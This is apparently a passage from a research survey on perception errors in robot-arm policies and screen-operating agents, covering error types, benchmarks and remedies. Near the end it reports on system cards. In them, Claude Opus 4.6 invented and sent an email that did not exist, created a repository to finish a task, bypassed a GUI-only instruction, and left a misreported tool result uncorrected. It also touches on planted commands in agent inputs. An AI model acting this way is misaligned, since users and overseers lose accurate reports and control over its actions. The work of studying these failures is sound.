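In *LA4VLA* (2026), removing the picture also scattered a policy's movements, and a conflicting picture could send the arm in the opposite direction to the instruction. Sometimes a policy barely needs the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. If each scene appears with only one task in training, a policy can identify the task from the scene without using the instruction. That would explain why the arm still fetched the salad dressing when told "xxx".

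To distinguish between these possibilities, Zhang and colleagues ran two tests and recorded where the gripper first closed. First they swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. Five of the six policies went to the object's old position almost every time, while π0.5 reached the object at its new position in 42 of 200 attempts. Then they left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place associated with the scene's original task. π0 and π0-FAST, and usually π0.5, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. So some policies chose a remembered destination based on the scene, and others based on the instruction.

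A policy that moves to an object's remembered position may still have seen the object, so the researchers measured how much attention went from the words naming the object to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. In π0 and π0-FAST, attention did not shift to the new position. This difference existed before the policies were trained on LIBERO, so that training can't have caused it.

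Attention alone doesn't show that π0.5 used the bottle's position. To test this, the researchers blocked two routes by which the instruction influences movement. One passes through the image, linking the object's name to a place in the picture. The other runs directly from the words to the movement. They also used a stricter count that excluded closes that could have been accidental matches with another task's usual place. This lowered π0.5's baseline from 42 successful reaches to 29:

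| Route blocked | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Directly from words to movement | 64 |

So π0.5 located the object in at least some attempts, and this information influenced the arm, but the direct route often overrode it. When the objects were in their usual places, π0.5 still reached 199 of 200 with the direct route blocked, which explains why ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict. π0 never reached moved objects when either route was blocked, which fits a policy that had lost the ability to locate them by name.

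This is the strongest evidence in the dispute because it comes from changing the policy's internal connections, but it covers only where an arm reaches, in simulation, on a few tasks. It doesn't explain why an arm continues after missing its target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *ReViP* by making a real robot's gripper close early, near a cup it had not picked up. The policy, π0, also receives proprioception, which is data about the robot's own position and joints. In 46 of 50 trials, the robot carried on to the destination without the cup. With proprioception switched off, it did so in only 17 and went back for the cup in the other 33.

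The robot had therefore often relied on its sense of its own body instead of the visible cup. But 17 trials still failed without that sense, so it can't be the whole explanation. It also can't explain why π0.5 returned to old places in Zhang and colleagues' tests, because that version of the policy received only images and the instruction.

"State hallucination" fairly describes how a robot behaves, but it doesn't identify a cause. The evidence so far suggests that memory often determines where the arm goes, while the cameras help guide the movement once it starts. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) uses the similar term "action hallucination" for an action that breaks physical constraints, such as moving through a solid obstacle. Closing a gripper on air breaks no physical constraint, so it would not count as an action hallucination, although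 a plan that failed because of it would count as a "plan hallucination".

### Choosing a remedy for the cause

Soh and Lim show that the kind of error they describe can occur even when a policy has perfect information about the scene. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or the right. Many policies use a continuous function to turn random noise into a movement. If some noise values send the robot left and others send it right, values in between can send it into the island. Soh and Lim suggest having the policy first make a discrete choice between left and right.

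For π0.5's conflict between sight and memory, Zhang and colleagues strengthen one route and suppress the other while the policy is running:

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

Here $v$ is the movement the policy would normally compute, $v_g$ is the part that depends on finding the named object in the image, and $v_d$ is the part that comes directly from the words. The researchers set $a$ to 5 and $b$ to 1. Suppose positive numbers point toward the object's new place and negative ones toward its old place. If $v$ is −1, $v_g$ is 0.3 and $v_d$ is −1.5, the corrected movement is −1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the arm moves toward the new place instead of the old one.

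When grocery items were moved, this raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The method did not help with the barbecue sauce, where the words in the instruction drew little attention to the right object. If a policy can't find the object in the picture, there is no useful signal to amplify, and the policy probably needs different training.

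A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can make things worse. Another method, CAG, strengthens the influence of the whole instruction, which seems sensible for a robot that doesn't follow instructions. When the alphabet soup was moved, CAG reduced π0.5's correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50. The gripper usually closed on the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

Removing proprioception would also be a crude response to the empty-gripper problem, since it lowered success on the normal task from 70% to 40% in Li and colleagues' tests. They instead added a separate MLLM that monitors the scene and gives the policy information, such as whether the object is still in the gripper. This improved results on their benchmark, but the added model could misread the scene too.

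### Physical harm in tests and in prospect

Suh and colleagues measured physical effects directly, although they caused the errors by interfering with the cameras. These are results for π0.5 in simulation when the wrist camera failed at the start of a task:

| Share of attempts | Normal | Black picture | Frozen picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Another object moved more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
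| Sustained contact force above 100 newtons | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

A frozen camera image was more dangerous than a black one here, probably because the policy kept responding to a scene that no longer existed. Black images could cause more drops, though. When the wrist camera's view went black after the gripper had closed, versions of π0.5 and GR00T without proprioception dropped the object in 28.7% and 42.7% of attempts, respectively.

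The researchers also tested π0.5 on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. With the main camera blacked out, it succeeded nine times, but in two of those successes it also touched something it shouldn't have, which a success rate alone would not show. With either fault in the wrist camera, it failed every time.

These experiments show that camera faults can lead to unwanted contact, displaced objects and drops, but not how often such harm follows when a policy hallucinates with working cameras. Zhou and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured whether tasks succeeded, not contact forces or damage. The risk of injury is still an inference. Soh and Lim argue that invalid actions could cause damage because robots carry them out, and Suh and colleagues cite an analysis in which unexpected activation accounted for more than 60% of 303 incidents between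 people and robots. That analysis doesn't show how often VLA policies cause accidents.

The danger also depends on what is in the place where the arm reaches. When π0.5 reached for where the soup had been, butter was there instead. In a kitchen, there might be a hot pan or someone's hand, but none of these experiments tested such cases.

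## Screen-operating agents that misread the interface

GUI agents usually leave a record of what they took to be on the screen, whereas robot arm policies often leave no record of how they interpreted a scene. At each step, a typical GUI agent receives a screenshot, the user's request and a list of its earlier actions. It writes a few lines of reasoning, then outputs a command, such as a click at specific coordinates. If it clicks on an empty corner and its reasoning mentions a back arrow there, it is fairly clear that it hallucinated the arrow. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, used such records to sort GUI agents' errors into types, measure how often three agents made them and train the agents to make fewer.

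### Errors that better use of the screen would prevent

Jin and colleagues call an action hallucinated if the agent prefers it even though a clearly better one was available from the same information. That information, $\tilde{s}_t$, consists of the current screenshot, the user's request and the history. The agent gives each possible action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid \tilde{s}_t)$. Each action also has a value $Q(\tilde{s}_t, a)$, the reward to expect from taking it and then acting as well as the available information allows. If $a^*$ is the action with the highest value, then $a_t$ is hallucinated when

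$$\pi(a_t \mid \tilde{s}_t) > \pi(a^* \mid \tilde{s}_t) \quad \text{and} \quad Q(\tilde{s}_t, a^*) - Q(\tilde{s}_t, a_t) > \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance for small differences.

Suppose a user wants to return to the previous screen of a phone app that shows no back arrow. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to clicking in the empty corner and 0.3 to using the phone's own back command. If the click has a value of 0.2, the command has a value of 0.9 and the tolerance is 0.1, the click is hallucinated, because the gap between the two values exceeds the tolerance. If the corner had contained an arrow, the two actions would have had nearly the same value, and either would have been acceptable.

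The definition excludes errors caused by hidden state because $Q$ depends only on what the agent could know. For example, two invoices may look identical on the screen although the page's code marks one as out of date. If the agent has no way to tell which is current, clicking either has the same expected value, so opening the wrong one is bad luck rather than hallucination. A test that compares the agent's click with a recorded correct answer would still count it as an error.

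Nobody can calculate the best possible policy for a real phone, so Jin and colleagues use the judgement of experts who see only what the agent saw. They treat the formula as a standard and do not measure it.

Their definition is broader than the one used so far because it includes an agent that reads the screen correctly and then ignores its instructions. It is also narrower because it excludes a false statement about the screen if the agent still does the right thing. The definition works for counting failed steps, but it would miss an agent that completes a task and then gives the user a false account of the screen.

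### Eight types of error

Jin and colleagues built their list from failures in two collections of recorded phone tasks, AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey. Four types concern perception and four concern reasoning:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot state | The overall status of the screen | Starting a task while the page is still loading |
| Element existence | An element that isn't there | Clicking a nonexistent back arrow |
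| Element attribute | An element's look, function or way of working | Tapping a button when the task requires moving a slider |
| Element relation | Positions of elements and links between them | Aiming for "Continue listening" but clicking an area that does nothing |
| Instruction | A direct instruction for the current step | Trying to open the settings when told to click the first slide |
| Context | Consistency with the history, the permitted actions or the agent's own reasoning | Typing different text from the text supplied |
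| Logic | The steps of the argument | Going back in order to find meeting details, for no reason |
| Fact | Knowledge of the outside world | Taking Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris |

Element existence errors are object hallucinations on a screen. In one published case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to return to the previous screen and identified a back arrow at the bottom left, where the screenshot was blank. Many apps have such an arrow, so the model probably relied on what screens usually contain, much as a captioning model adds a fork when describing a plate of food. Jin and colleagues match this type to the object class in Bai and colleagues' survey.

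Misreading the state shown in a screenshot corresponds to misrepresenting a scene. In another case, the agent had to enter a four-digit PIN ending in 7. The screen showed that three digits were already in, but the agent concluded that it still had to enter the third, a 3. It could make this error about its progress even if it identified every key on the keypad correctly. Pressing 3 would complete the PIN with the wrong digit, whereas clicking an invented arrow might do nothing.

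The types are less distinct than they appear in the table. Jin and colleagues also label the PIN error a context error, because the agent could have worked out the next digit from its history. A single element can also reveal the state of the whole screen. They classify a misread loading symbol as a state error because clicking it changes nothing, but a misread play button as an attribute error because clicking it has an effect. Overlooking a visible element also counts as an attribute error, so the scheme covers omissions, unlike He and colleagues' two forms.

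### Choosing judges and counting errors

Three judge models measured the agents' error rates. To choose them, Jin and colleagues labelled a set of agents' answers by hand, allowing up to three types for each because the types overlap. A candidate judge had to name one type or say that there was no serious hallucination. Its credibility is the share of answers for which its choice was among the experts' labels:

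$$\text{Credibility} = \frac{\text{answers where the judge's choice is among the expert labels}}{\text{all answers}}$$

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest credibility, at 0.814, compared with 0.688 for Seed-1.8 and 0.600 for Qwen3-VL. The later measurement only requires deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination, and Gemini was right 89.8% of the time. Judging by the published scores, about two thirds of the answers contained one, so flagging every answer would have been right about 67% of the time.

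These scores may be somewhat too high, because the annotators added or changed labels when they all found a judge's reasoning persuasive. That can correct mistakes, but it also makes the labels more likely to match the judges' verdicts. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about one in five of the acceptable answers. Those were deliberately difficult cases, in which the agent did something valid that differed from the recorded answer, such as tapping an app's icon instead of using the command that opens it.

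With the chosen judges, Jin and colleagues compared three agents before and after training them on 9,000 samples:

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | Seed-1.8 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5% → 25.0% | 56.6% → 24.5% | 56.7% → 26.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 54.5% → 21.3% | 39.0% → 23.0% | 41.8% → 22.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.3% → 21.7% | 38.5% → 21.6% | 40.2% → 23.0% |

All three judges found large improvements, though they disagreed by 15 points about how often GUI-Owl initially hallucinated. None of these figures measures how often GUI agents hallucinate in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks on which agents tend to fail and tested small open models with about 7 billion parameters. The rates also cover all eight types of hallucination, not just misreading the screen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, most often got relations between elements wrong. UI-TARS, which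 was trained to operate screens, made fewer perception errors but more often ignored instructions.

The selection of tasks could also exaggerate the improvement. If the pool contains tasks that these agents had failed, a retrained version would probably do better on some of them by chance. False alarms, on the other hand, would make the remaining rate look too high. If Gemini wrongly flagged a tenth of acceptable answers, about a third of Qwen2.5-VL's remaining 25% would be false alarms.

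### Describing the screen before acting

The training teaches the agents to follow four steps taken from a model of military decision-making. Take a shopping task in which the agent is looking for the best deal:

1. **Observe.** The agent writes down the important elements on the screen, such as a price of $209 and the label "Used".
2. **Orient.** It relates them to the request and its history, including prices it found earlier on another site.
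3. **Decide.** It concludes that it should add this item to the cart.
4. **Act.** It outputs the coordinates of the button, checks that the click matches its decision and writes a summary for the next step.

The agents first learned this pattern from 3,000 examples with reasoning written by a larger model. They then practised on 6,000 more through reinforcement learning, with fixed rules instead of a reward model scoring each attempt. An attempt earns up to two points for following the format, another for the right kind of action, and either one more for clicking in the right place or half a point for details such as the right text. The score does not depend on whether the description of the screen is true, so the training rewards accurate observation only indirectly, when it leads to a correct action.

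By leaving out parts of the training, Jin and colleagues estimated what each contributed. These are the hallucination rates according to Gemini:

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 54.5% | 41.3% |
| Examples without the four steps | 39.2% | 34.0% | 35.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 35.8% | 30.9% | 30.0% |
| Examples with the four steps | 29.3% | 26.9% | 29.1% |
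| The same, then reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 21.3% | 21.7% |

More than half of the improvement in Qwen2.5-VL and GUI-Owl came from training on examples without the four steps. Adding the steps lowered the rate by another 7 to 10 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 4 to 7 more. Some of the first gain may come from practice on similar tasks, since two thirds of the training samples came from the same two collections as the failures on which the eight types are based.

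ScreenSpot-Pro, a separate test of finding elements in professional software, gives better evidence that the whole method generalises. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on it fell from 22.6% to 17.3% after training on plain examples, but rose to 31.3% with the full method. Earlier evidence linked longer reasoning to more hallucination in some perception tests. These agents also write out their reasoning, but they begin with what is visible, and they are graded during training on the action that follows.

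### Where wrong clicks land

Even an agent that has found the right button can miss it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, placed unusual but easily recognised icons at random on Windows wallpapers and asked two small models to click on one of them. Because the researchers knew the position of every icon, they could sort the wrong clicks into three types:

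- A biased click lands close to the target but outside it.
- A misleading click lands on or near another icon.
- A confusion click lands near no icon at all.

The sorting depends on the distance from the click to the edge of an icon's box. If the box runs from $x_1$ to $x_2$ across the screen and from $y_1$ to $y_2$ down it, the distance of a click at $(x, y)$ is

$$d = \sqrt{d_x^2 + d_y^2}, \qquad d_x = \max(x_1 - x,\ 0,\ x - x_2), \qquad d_y = \max(y_1 - y,\ 0,\ y - y_2)$$

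Coordinates run from 0 to 1. If a target spans 0.40 to 0.45 in both directions, a click at (0.48, 0.49) misses by 0.03 across and 0.04 down, so its distance from the target, $d$, is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.06, the click counts as biased because $d$ is below the threshold. The algorithm looks for another nearby icon only if $d$ exceeds the threshold.

Biased clicks made up a substantial share of the errors, and confusion clicks made up a small share. On ScreenSpot, an established test with real interfaces, one of the models, ShowUI-2B, hit the target 75.9% of the time. Another 8.6% of its clicks missed by a relative distance of less than 0.05, so more than a third of its errors were near misses. It missed by 0.30 or more on 6.1% of all its clicks.

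Tao and colleagues treat biased clicks as hallucinations in which the model has recognised the icon but misplaced it. They infer that the model recognised the icon from where the click landed, which is reasonable when icons are scattered at random. Many of these errors look more like poor aim than false perception, like a robot arm stopping two centimetres short of a cup. They can still be harmful, because in a crowded toolbar a click can narrowly miss "Save" and land on "Delete". The algorithm would still classify that click as biased because it checks the distance to the target first.

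The scores a model gives to possible digits may reveal some of the more serious errors. These models write coordinates as text, one digit at a time, so if 7 scores highest after the decimal point, 6 and 8 should score higher than 1 or 2. Tao and colleagues found that this pattern often did not hold for misleading and confusion clicks, and they used it to build a confidence measure that combines the top digit's score with how smoothly the scores fall on either side. Both models in the study have only 2 billion parameters, so the mix of errors could be quite different in larger agents.

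### Training mobile agents to back out

Sometimes no click is right, because a pop-up covers the button or the screen doesn't match the instruction. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful agent as one whose actions are supported by the screen and the instruction, and match its own stated reasoning. An agent that writes "I should stop here" and then clicks fails the second requirement. When the evidence is missing or contradictory, a faithful agent goes back, returns to the home screen or ends the task.

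To test this, they altered ordinary steps from recorded phone tasks by covering parts of the screen, tampering with its content or changing the goal. In these trap steps, the original action no longer makes sense. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B in two stages, first on examples of the right response and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of steps with the correct action:

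| Agent | Trap steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 4.0% | 64.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 13.9% | 60.4% |
| After the first stage | 71.2% | 60.6% |
| After both stages | 80.2% | 65.6% |
| After training without trap steps | 16.8% | 67.1% |

The last row shows that training on ordinary steps alone hardly taught the agent to stop, so the improvement came mainly from the trap examples. The early MLLMs that had seen few examples of absent objects had a similar problem.

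The second stage had a technical obstacle. The usual method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same step and subtracts the group's average reward from each. If all eight attempts at a step succeed, each has a reward of 1 and an average of 1, so the difference is zero and the agent learns nothing. This happens often when the right answer is a single command such as "back". Hu and colleagues add two imaginary attempts to every group, one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1:

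$$\text{Average} = \frac{8 \times 1 + 0 + 1}{10} = 0.9$$

If all eight attempts succeed, each is now 0.1 above the average, so the training still reinforces it. If all eight fail, the average is 0.1 and each attempt is 0.1 below it. A further adjustment scales the update according to how much the rewards vary. Together, these changes raised success on trap steps by only about two points over ordinary GRPO, from 78.3% to 80.2%. Most of the gain had already come from the first-stage examples.

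The results were less reassuring when Hu and colleagues trained an agent on one collection of phone tasks and tested it on another:

| Trained on → tested on | Trap steps, before → after | Ordinary steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AITZ → AndroidControl | 16.8% → 51.7% | 61.5% → 50.7% |
| AndroidControl → AITZ | 7.5% → 76.7% | 53.3% → 35.1% |

The agents still became much better at handling traps, but lost 11 and 18 points on ordinary steps. They may have learned to back out of screens that merely looked unfamiliar. The scores don't separate this mistake from other errors that unfamiliar apps could have caused.

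### Requests that the screen contradicts

Strong general-purpose models have the same difficulty when a user asks for something impossible. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave agents 30 contradictory or infeasible tasks on a simulated desktop, such as finding a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago or cropping a picture to negative dimensions. According to a judge model, GPT-5 set out to do the task anyway in 96.6% of cases and Claude Opus 4 in 70.0%. The flaw is in the instruction itself, so these tasks test whether an agent questions a request more than whether it reads the screen correctly.

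*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) separates the two problems. Its benchmark, ConflictGUI, starts with real phone screens and feasible instructions, then changes each instruction in one of two ways. Some new instructions contradict themselves, for example by telling the agent to click "Delete" to save a file. Others contradict the screen, for example by asking for the red button when every visible button is blue. In both cases, the agent should end the task and report the problem.

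The table covers instructions that contradict the screen, with and without an added prompt telling the agent to check feasibility first. The last column shows how well the agent did on feasible instructions:

| Model | Stopped, no prompt | Stopped, with prompt | Feasible steps correct, no prompt → with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 48.4% | 76.2% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 42.2% | 69.7% → 67.2% |
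| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.4% | 36.6% | 77.4% → 76.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 2.0% | 4.0% | 74.6% → 73.8% |

Without the prompt, even the strongest models almost never stopped. The prompt greatly helped GPT-5 and Claude, as it had helped the household planners on RoboAbstention, and it barely reduced their performance on feasible steps, which RoboAbstention did not include. It had little effect on UI-Venus, which was trained specifically to operate screens. Claude was better than GPT-5 at spotting self-contradictory instructions, stopping on 31.5% of them without the prompt, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.

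Not every failure to stop is a hallucination. In 74.4% of the conflicts with the screen, GPT-5 still used the kind of action that the original instruction had called for, which usually means it carried on despite the conflict. In about a quarter, it neither stopped nor used that kind of action. Some of those responses may have been sensible, such as scrolling to look for a red button further down, but ConflictGUI tests one screen at a time and doesn't count looking further as a correct response. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are older than today's flagship models, which may stop more often.

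Developers already write similar instructions into their agents, in quite different ways. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, includes a keyword for declaring a task infeasible. The prompt in *OS-Symphony* (2026) tells the agent not to assume that an element exists and to click only on what is clearly visible. *Agent Alpha* (2026) warns the agent that the task may be impossible, but only after its search has passed a set length, by which time it may have tried many actions. How readily an agent stops therefore depends on both the model and the software around it, and test results for one set-up may not carry over to another.

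With open models, developers can also intervene in the calculations. Huang and colleagues' method, ConflictGuard, compares the model's activations on feasible and conflicting versions of the same instruction to find a pattern typical of conflicts. When that pattern appears during a task, the software adds a second pattern that pushes the model towards ending the task:

$$h' = h + m\,\alpha\,v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $v$ is the pattern for stopping and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The switch $m$ is 1 if the software detects a conflict and 0 otherwise. Together with the feasibility prompt, this adjustment raised Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of stopping to 71.4% when the screen contradicted the instruction, and the model still got 76.4% of feasible steps right. Without the switch, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B's success on feasible steps fell from 70.8% to 46.2%, because the push towards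 stopping applied to every step.

Real tasks are harder, since an agent may have to open several pages before it can tell that an item is missing. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 50 such tasks. It handled 2% correctly on its own, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard.

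## False readings that lead an agent to take a harmful action

An agent that clicks on an invented back arrow usually wastes a step, but one that misreads the payee on a payment form may send someone's money to a stranger. Counting hallucinations doesn't distinguish these errors. Neither do the error types that Jin and colleagues use, which describe what an agent misread but not what happened as a result. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) distinguish such errors by whether the false claim affects what the agent should be allowed to do.

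### Claims that decide whether an action is allowed

When an agent proposes an action, the right decision can be to allow it, block it or ask the user. Zhang and colleagues call a claim action-critical if, for the same user instruction and tool rules, the right decision depends on whether the claim is true.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice, and the agent claims that the account on the payment form belongs to the plumber. This claim is action-critical because the payment should go ahead only if the account is the plumber's. If the agent also claims that the invoice has a blue logo, that claim is not action-critical, because the logo's colour doesn't affect whether the payment should go ahead. A caption that invents a tree in the background is likewise harmless, because no decision depends on the tree.

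Whether a claim is action-critical depends on the action and the instruction as well as the picture. If a user with two invoices says "Pay the one with the blue logo", the correct payment depends on the logo's colour.

An agent can name every object correctly and still misread a scene in a way that leads to harmful action. Suppose a user asks it to start the dishwasher in a kitchen with a wet floor. Starting the dishwasher is fine if the floor has just been cleaned, but if a pipe under the sink has burst, the agent should stop and tell someone.

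### Measuring how often false claims become actions

Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination-to-action conversion when an unsupported claim changes what an agent does. The claim can satisfy a condition for acting, as when the agent misreads a stranger's name as the plumber's. It can substitute for a condition, as when the agent makes up an account number that is missing from the invoice. It can also mask a condition, as when the agent calls an invoice unpaid although the user paid it last week.

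Their measure, HACR, is the share of these claims that end in an unsafe action:

$$\text{HACR} = \frac{\text{unsafe executions}}{\text{unsupported action-critical claims}}$$

Suppose an agent makes 40 false claims while paying a batch of invoices. Twelve are action-critical, and three of those lead to unsafe payments. HACR is 3/12, or 25%, while an ordinary hallucination count is 40. The other nine critical claims might not have led to unsafe payments because the user declined the payment or the agent noticed its mistake on the next screen.

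Neither number is enough to choose between agents. The table adds two more invented agents that do the same work:

| Agent | False claims | Action-critical | Leading to unsafe actions | HACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| B | 10 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| C | 90 | 60 | 6 | 10% |

Agent B has the fewest false claims and agent C has the lowest HACR, but agent A does the least harm. HACR measures how well an agent and the software around it keep false claims from leading to unsafe actions. A developer also needs to know how many unsafe actions occur and roughly how much harm they do, because HACR counts a mistaken payment of $5 the same as one of $5,000.

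### What the 500-task audit can support

Zhang and colleagues audited 500 tasks and found 1,103 unsupported claims that were critical to an action. All of these claims led to unsafe actions when agents had no safeguard, compared with 49.6% when agents had only a safety prompt.

The researchers drew most of the tasks from tests designed to produce unsafe actions, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Three benchmarks of agents exposed to hostile content supplied 300 tasks, and a benchmark of risky tool calls supplied 100. The remaining 100 were harmless web tasks and questions about documents. They produced no unsupported critical claims, and the researchers left them out when calculating the rates.

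The 100.0% also seems to follow from the set-up. The audit uses records of actions that a model planned, and without a safeguard nothing blocks those actions. In the researchers' wider evaluation, the agent with no safeguard carried out the unsafe action in all 4,805 unsafe tasks. In real use, an agent might make a mistake, run into an error or be stopped by an attentive user.

The audit provides even less evidence about misread pictures, since only 50 of the 400 tasks behind the two rates come from a benchmark built around screenshots. Zhang and colleagues also count a claim as unsupported if it comes only from a source the agent has no reason to trust. An agent that correctly reads a false statement on a web page therefore makes an unsupported claim, although it hasn't hallucinated in the sense used here.

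The labels come from a single set of rules, which the researchers checked by having Claude Opus 4.7 judge 150 of the claims. Claude agreed that 95.3% were action-critical, but the rules had marked all 150 as critical, so the check couldn't show whether they had missed any. On whether a claim had trusted support, Claude agreed with the rules only 33.3% of the time, about what guessing among the three possible labels would give. Claude saw only the wording of each claim, not where the information came from, so the low agreement suggests that a reader can't tell a supported claim from an unsupported one by how the agent phrases it. It doesn't show that the rules were wrong.

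### Errors that arise unprompted and errors that someone plants

An agent can misread an unaltered screen because the text is small or because it expects a button that isn't there. It can also form a false belief because someone has altered the content to mislead it. Li and colleagues describe hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, with no active attacker, and treat deliberate manipulation of a model's inputs separately.

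An unprompted error and one caused by an adversary may lead to the same payment, but their risks should be estimated separately. Unprompted errors affect all sorts of details, most of which don't matter to any decision, while an adversary has a reason to target the few that do. A low error rate on ordinary screens is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when someone is trying to deceive it.

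An adversary can also plant a command instead of a false fact, but telling an agent to ignore suspicious commands doesn't protect it from false beliefs. In Zhang and colleagues' wider evaluation, agents with a safety prompt still took 51% of the unsafe actions in tasks with planted commands and 86% in tasks without them. The researchers attribute the gap to false beliefs that the prompt couldn't filter. But all the tasks without planted commands came from the benchmark of risky tool calls, so some of the gap may reflect differences between benchmarks.

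### Mistakes by OpenAI's Operator

Developers' own reports describe harmful mistakes that agents made without an adversary, but often leave the cause unclear. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an agent that operates a web browser from screenshots. The card treats harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model and hostile websites as three separate risks.

To estimate the rate of mistakes, OpenAI ran Operator without its safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially severe:

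- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, on two occasions.
- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item in a food delivery.

If the prompts were a random sample of real use, the true rate of these more serious errors could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI doesn't say what caused the errors. Operator might have misread a name in the address book, misunderstood the request or clicked on the wrong line. The list shows that a computer-using agent can harm its user by accident, but not that false perception was responsible.

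OpenAI found clearer evidence of misreading in tests that involved long strings of characters. In one, Operator had to find the genetic sequence of an Ebola virus strain in a public archive and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but misread or miscounted the letters every time. It made similar errors with Bitcoin wallet addresses and with API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service. Operator almost always read these from the screen, even though it could have copied and pasted them.

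Misreading a wallet address is especially risky because the address determines who receives the money. In OpenAI's tests of the first Operator, these misreadings made tasks fail, but OpenAI doesn't report that they sent money to anyone. That version ran on GPT-4o, so its reading errors are weak evidence of how often newer agents would make them.

### Sending an email that was never in the inbox

The closest documented case of an agent acting on content that wasn't on the screen is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Anthropic altered test computers so that the intended solution to each task was impossible. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email itself from hallucinated information and sent it. A recipient would have had no way to tell that the original didn't exist.

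Opus 4.6 might have falsely believed that it had seen the email, or it might have noticed that the email was missing and made up a replacement to finish the task, which would not be an error of perception. Anthropic lists the behaviour under "over-eagerness", which fits the second explanation better. Zhang and colleagues' definition covers both, because in either case the model substituted invented content for the email that the user wanted to send.

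Two other behaviours in the same tests look like deliberate workarounds. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, Opus 4.6 created the repository and an issue to tag. It also got around broken web pages by running code, despite explicit instructions to use only the graphical interface. Neither behaviour required a false belief about the screen, so better vision would not have prevented them.

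Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 occasionally showed the same missing-email behaviour. By default, Sonnet 4.6 was substantially more prone to over-eager workarounds than earlier models, but a system prompt discouraging them easily reduced the problem. Opus 4.6 had kept using workarounds despite such a prompt. Sonnet's response to the prompt suggests that the behaviour was partly a choice about how far to go to complete a task, although prompts can also make a model look more carefully for missing things, as they did for household planners.

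Another case from the Opus 4.6 card, involving text rather than a screen, shows how an expectation can displace an observation. Anthropic gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced the model's internal calculations and found that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's output. This resembles a language prior overriding a picture. But features associated with deception became active after the model had written 491, and Anthropic concluded that it then recognised the discrepancy. The misreport began without any apparent intent to deceive, but the model then, in some sense, represented it as false and left it uncorrected.

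Later results suggest improvement on related problems. *Section 4a*, part of a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 3.8% rate of hacking in GUI tasks when a prompt forbids it, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6. That rate measures workarounds, not misreadings. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, from the same notes, reports that Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 93.8% of 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. It hallucinated on the other 31 or so, and the test didn't require it to operate a screen. Neither result shows whether Mythos Preview would still invent a missing email and send it.

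### Checking before the action

It follows from Zhang and colleagues' work that an agent should have evidence from a source other than the model's own description of what it sees before taking a consequential action.

Asking the user to confirm an action can stop a mistake before it causes harm. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before actions such as buying something or sending an email, and estimates that this reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. It also refused most banking transactions. OpenAI kept both measures when it moved Operator to its o3 model.

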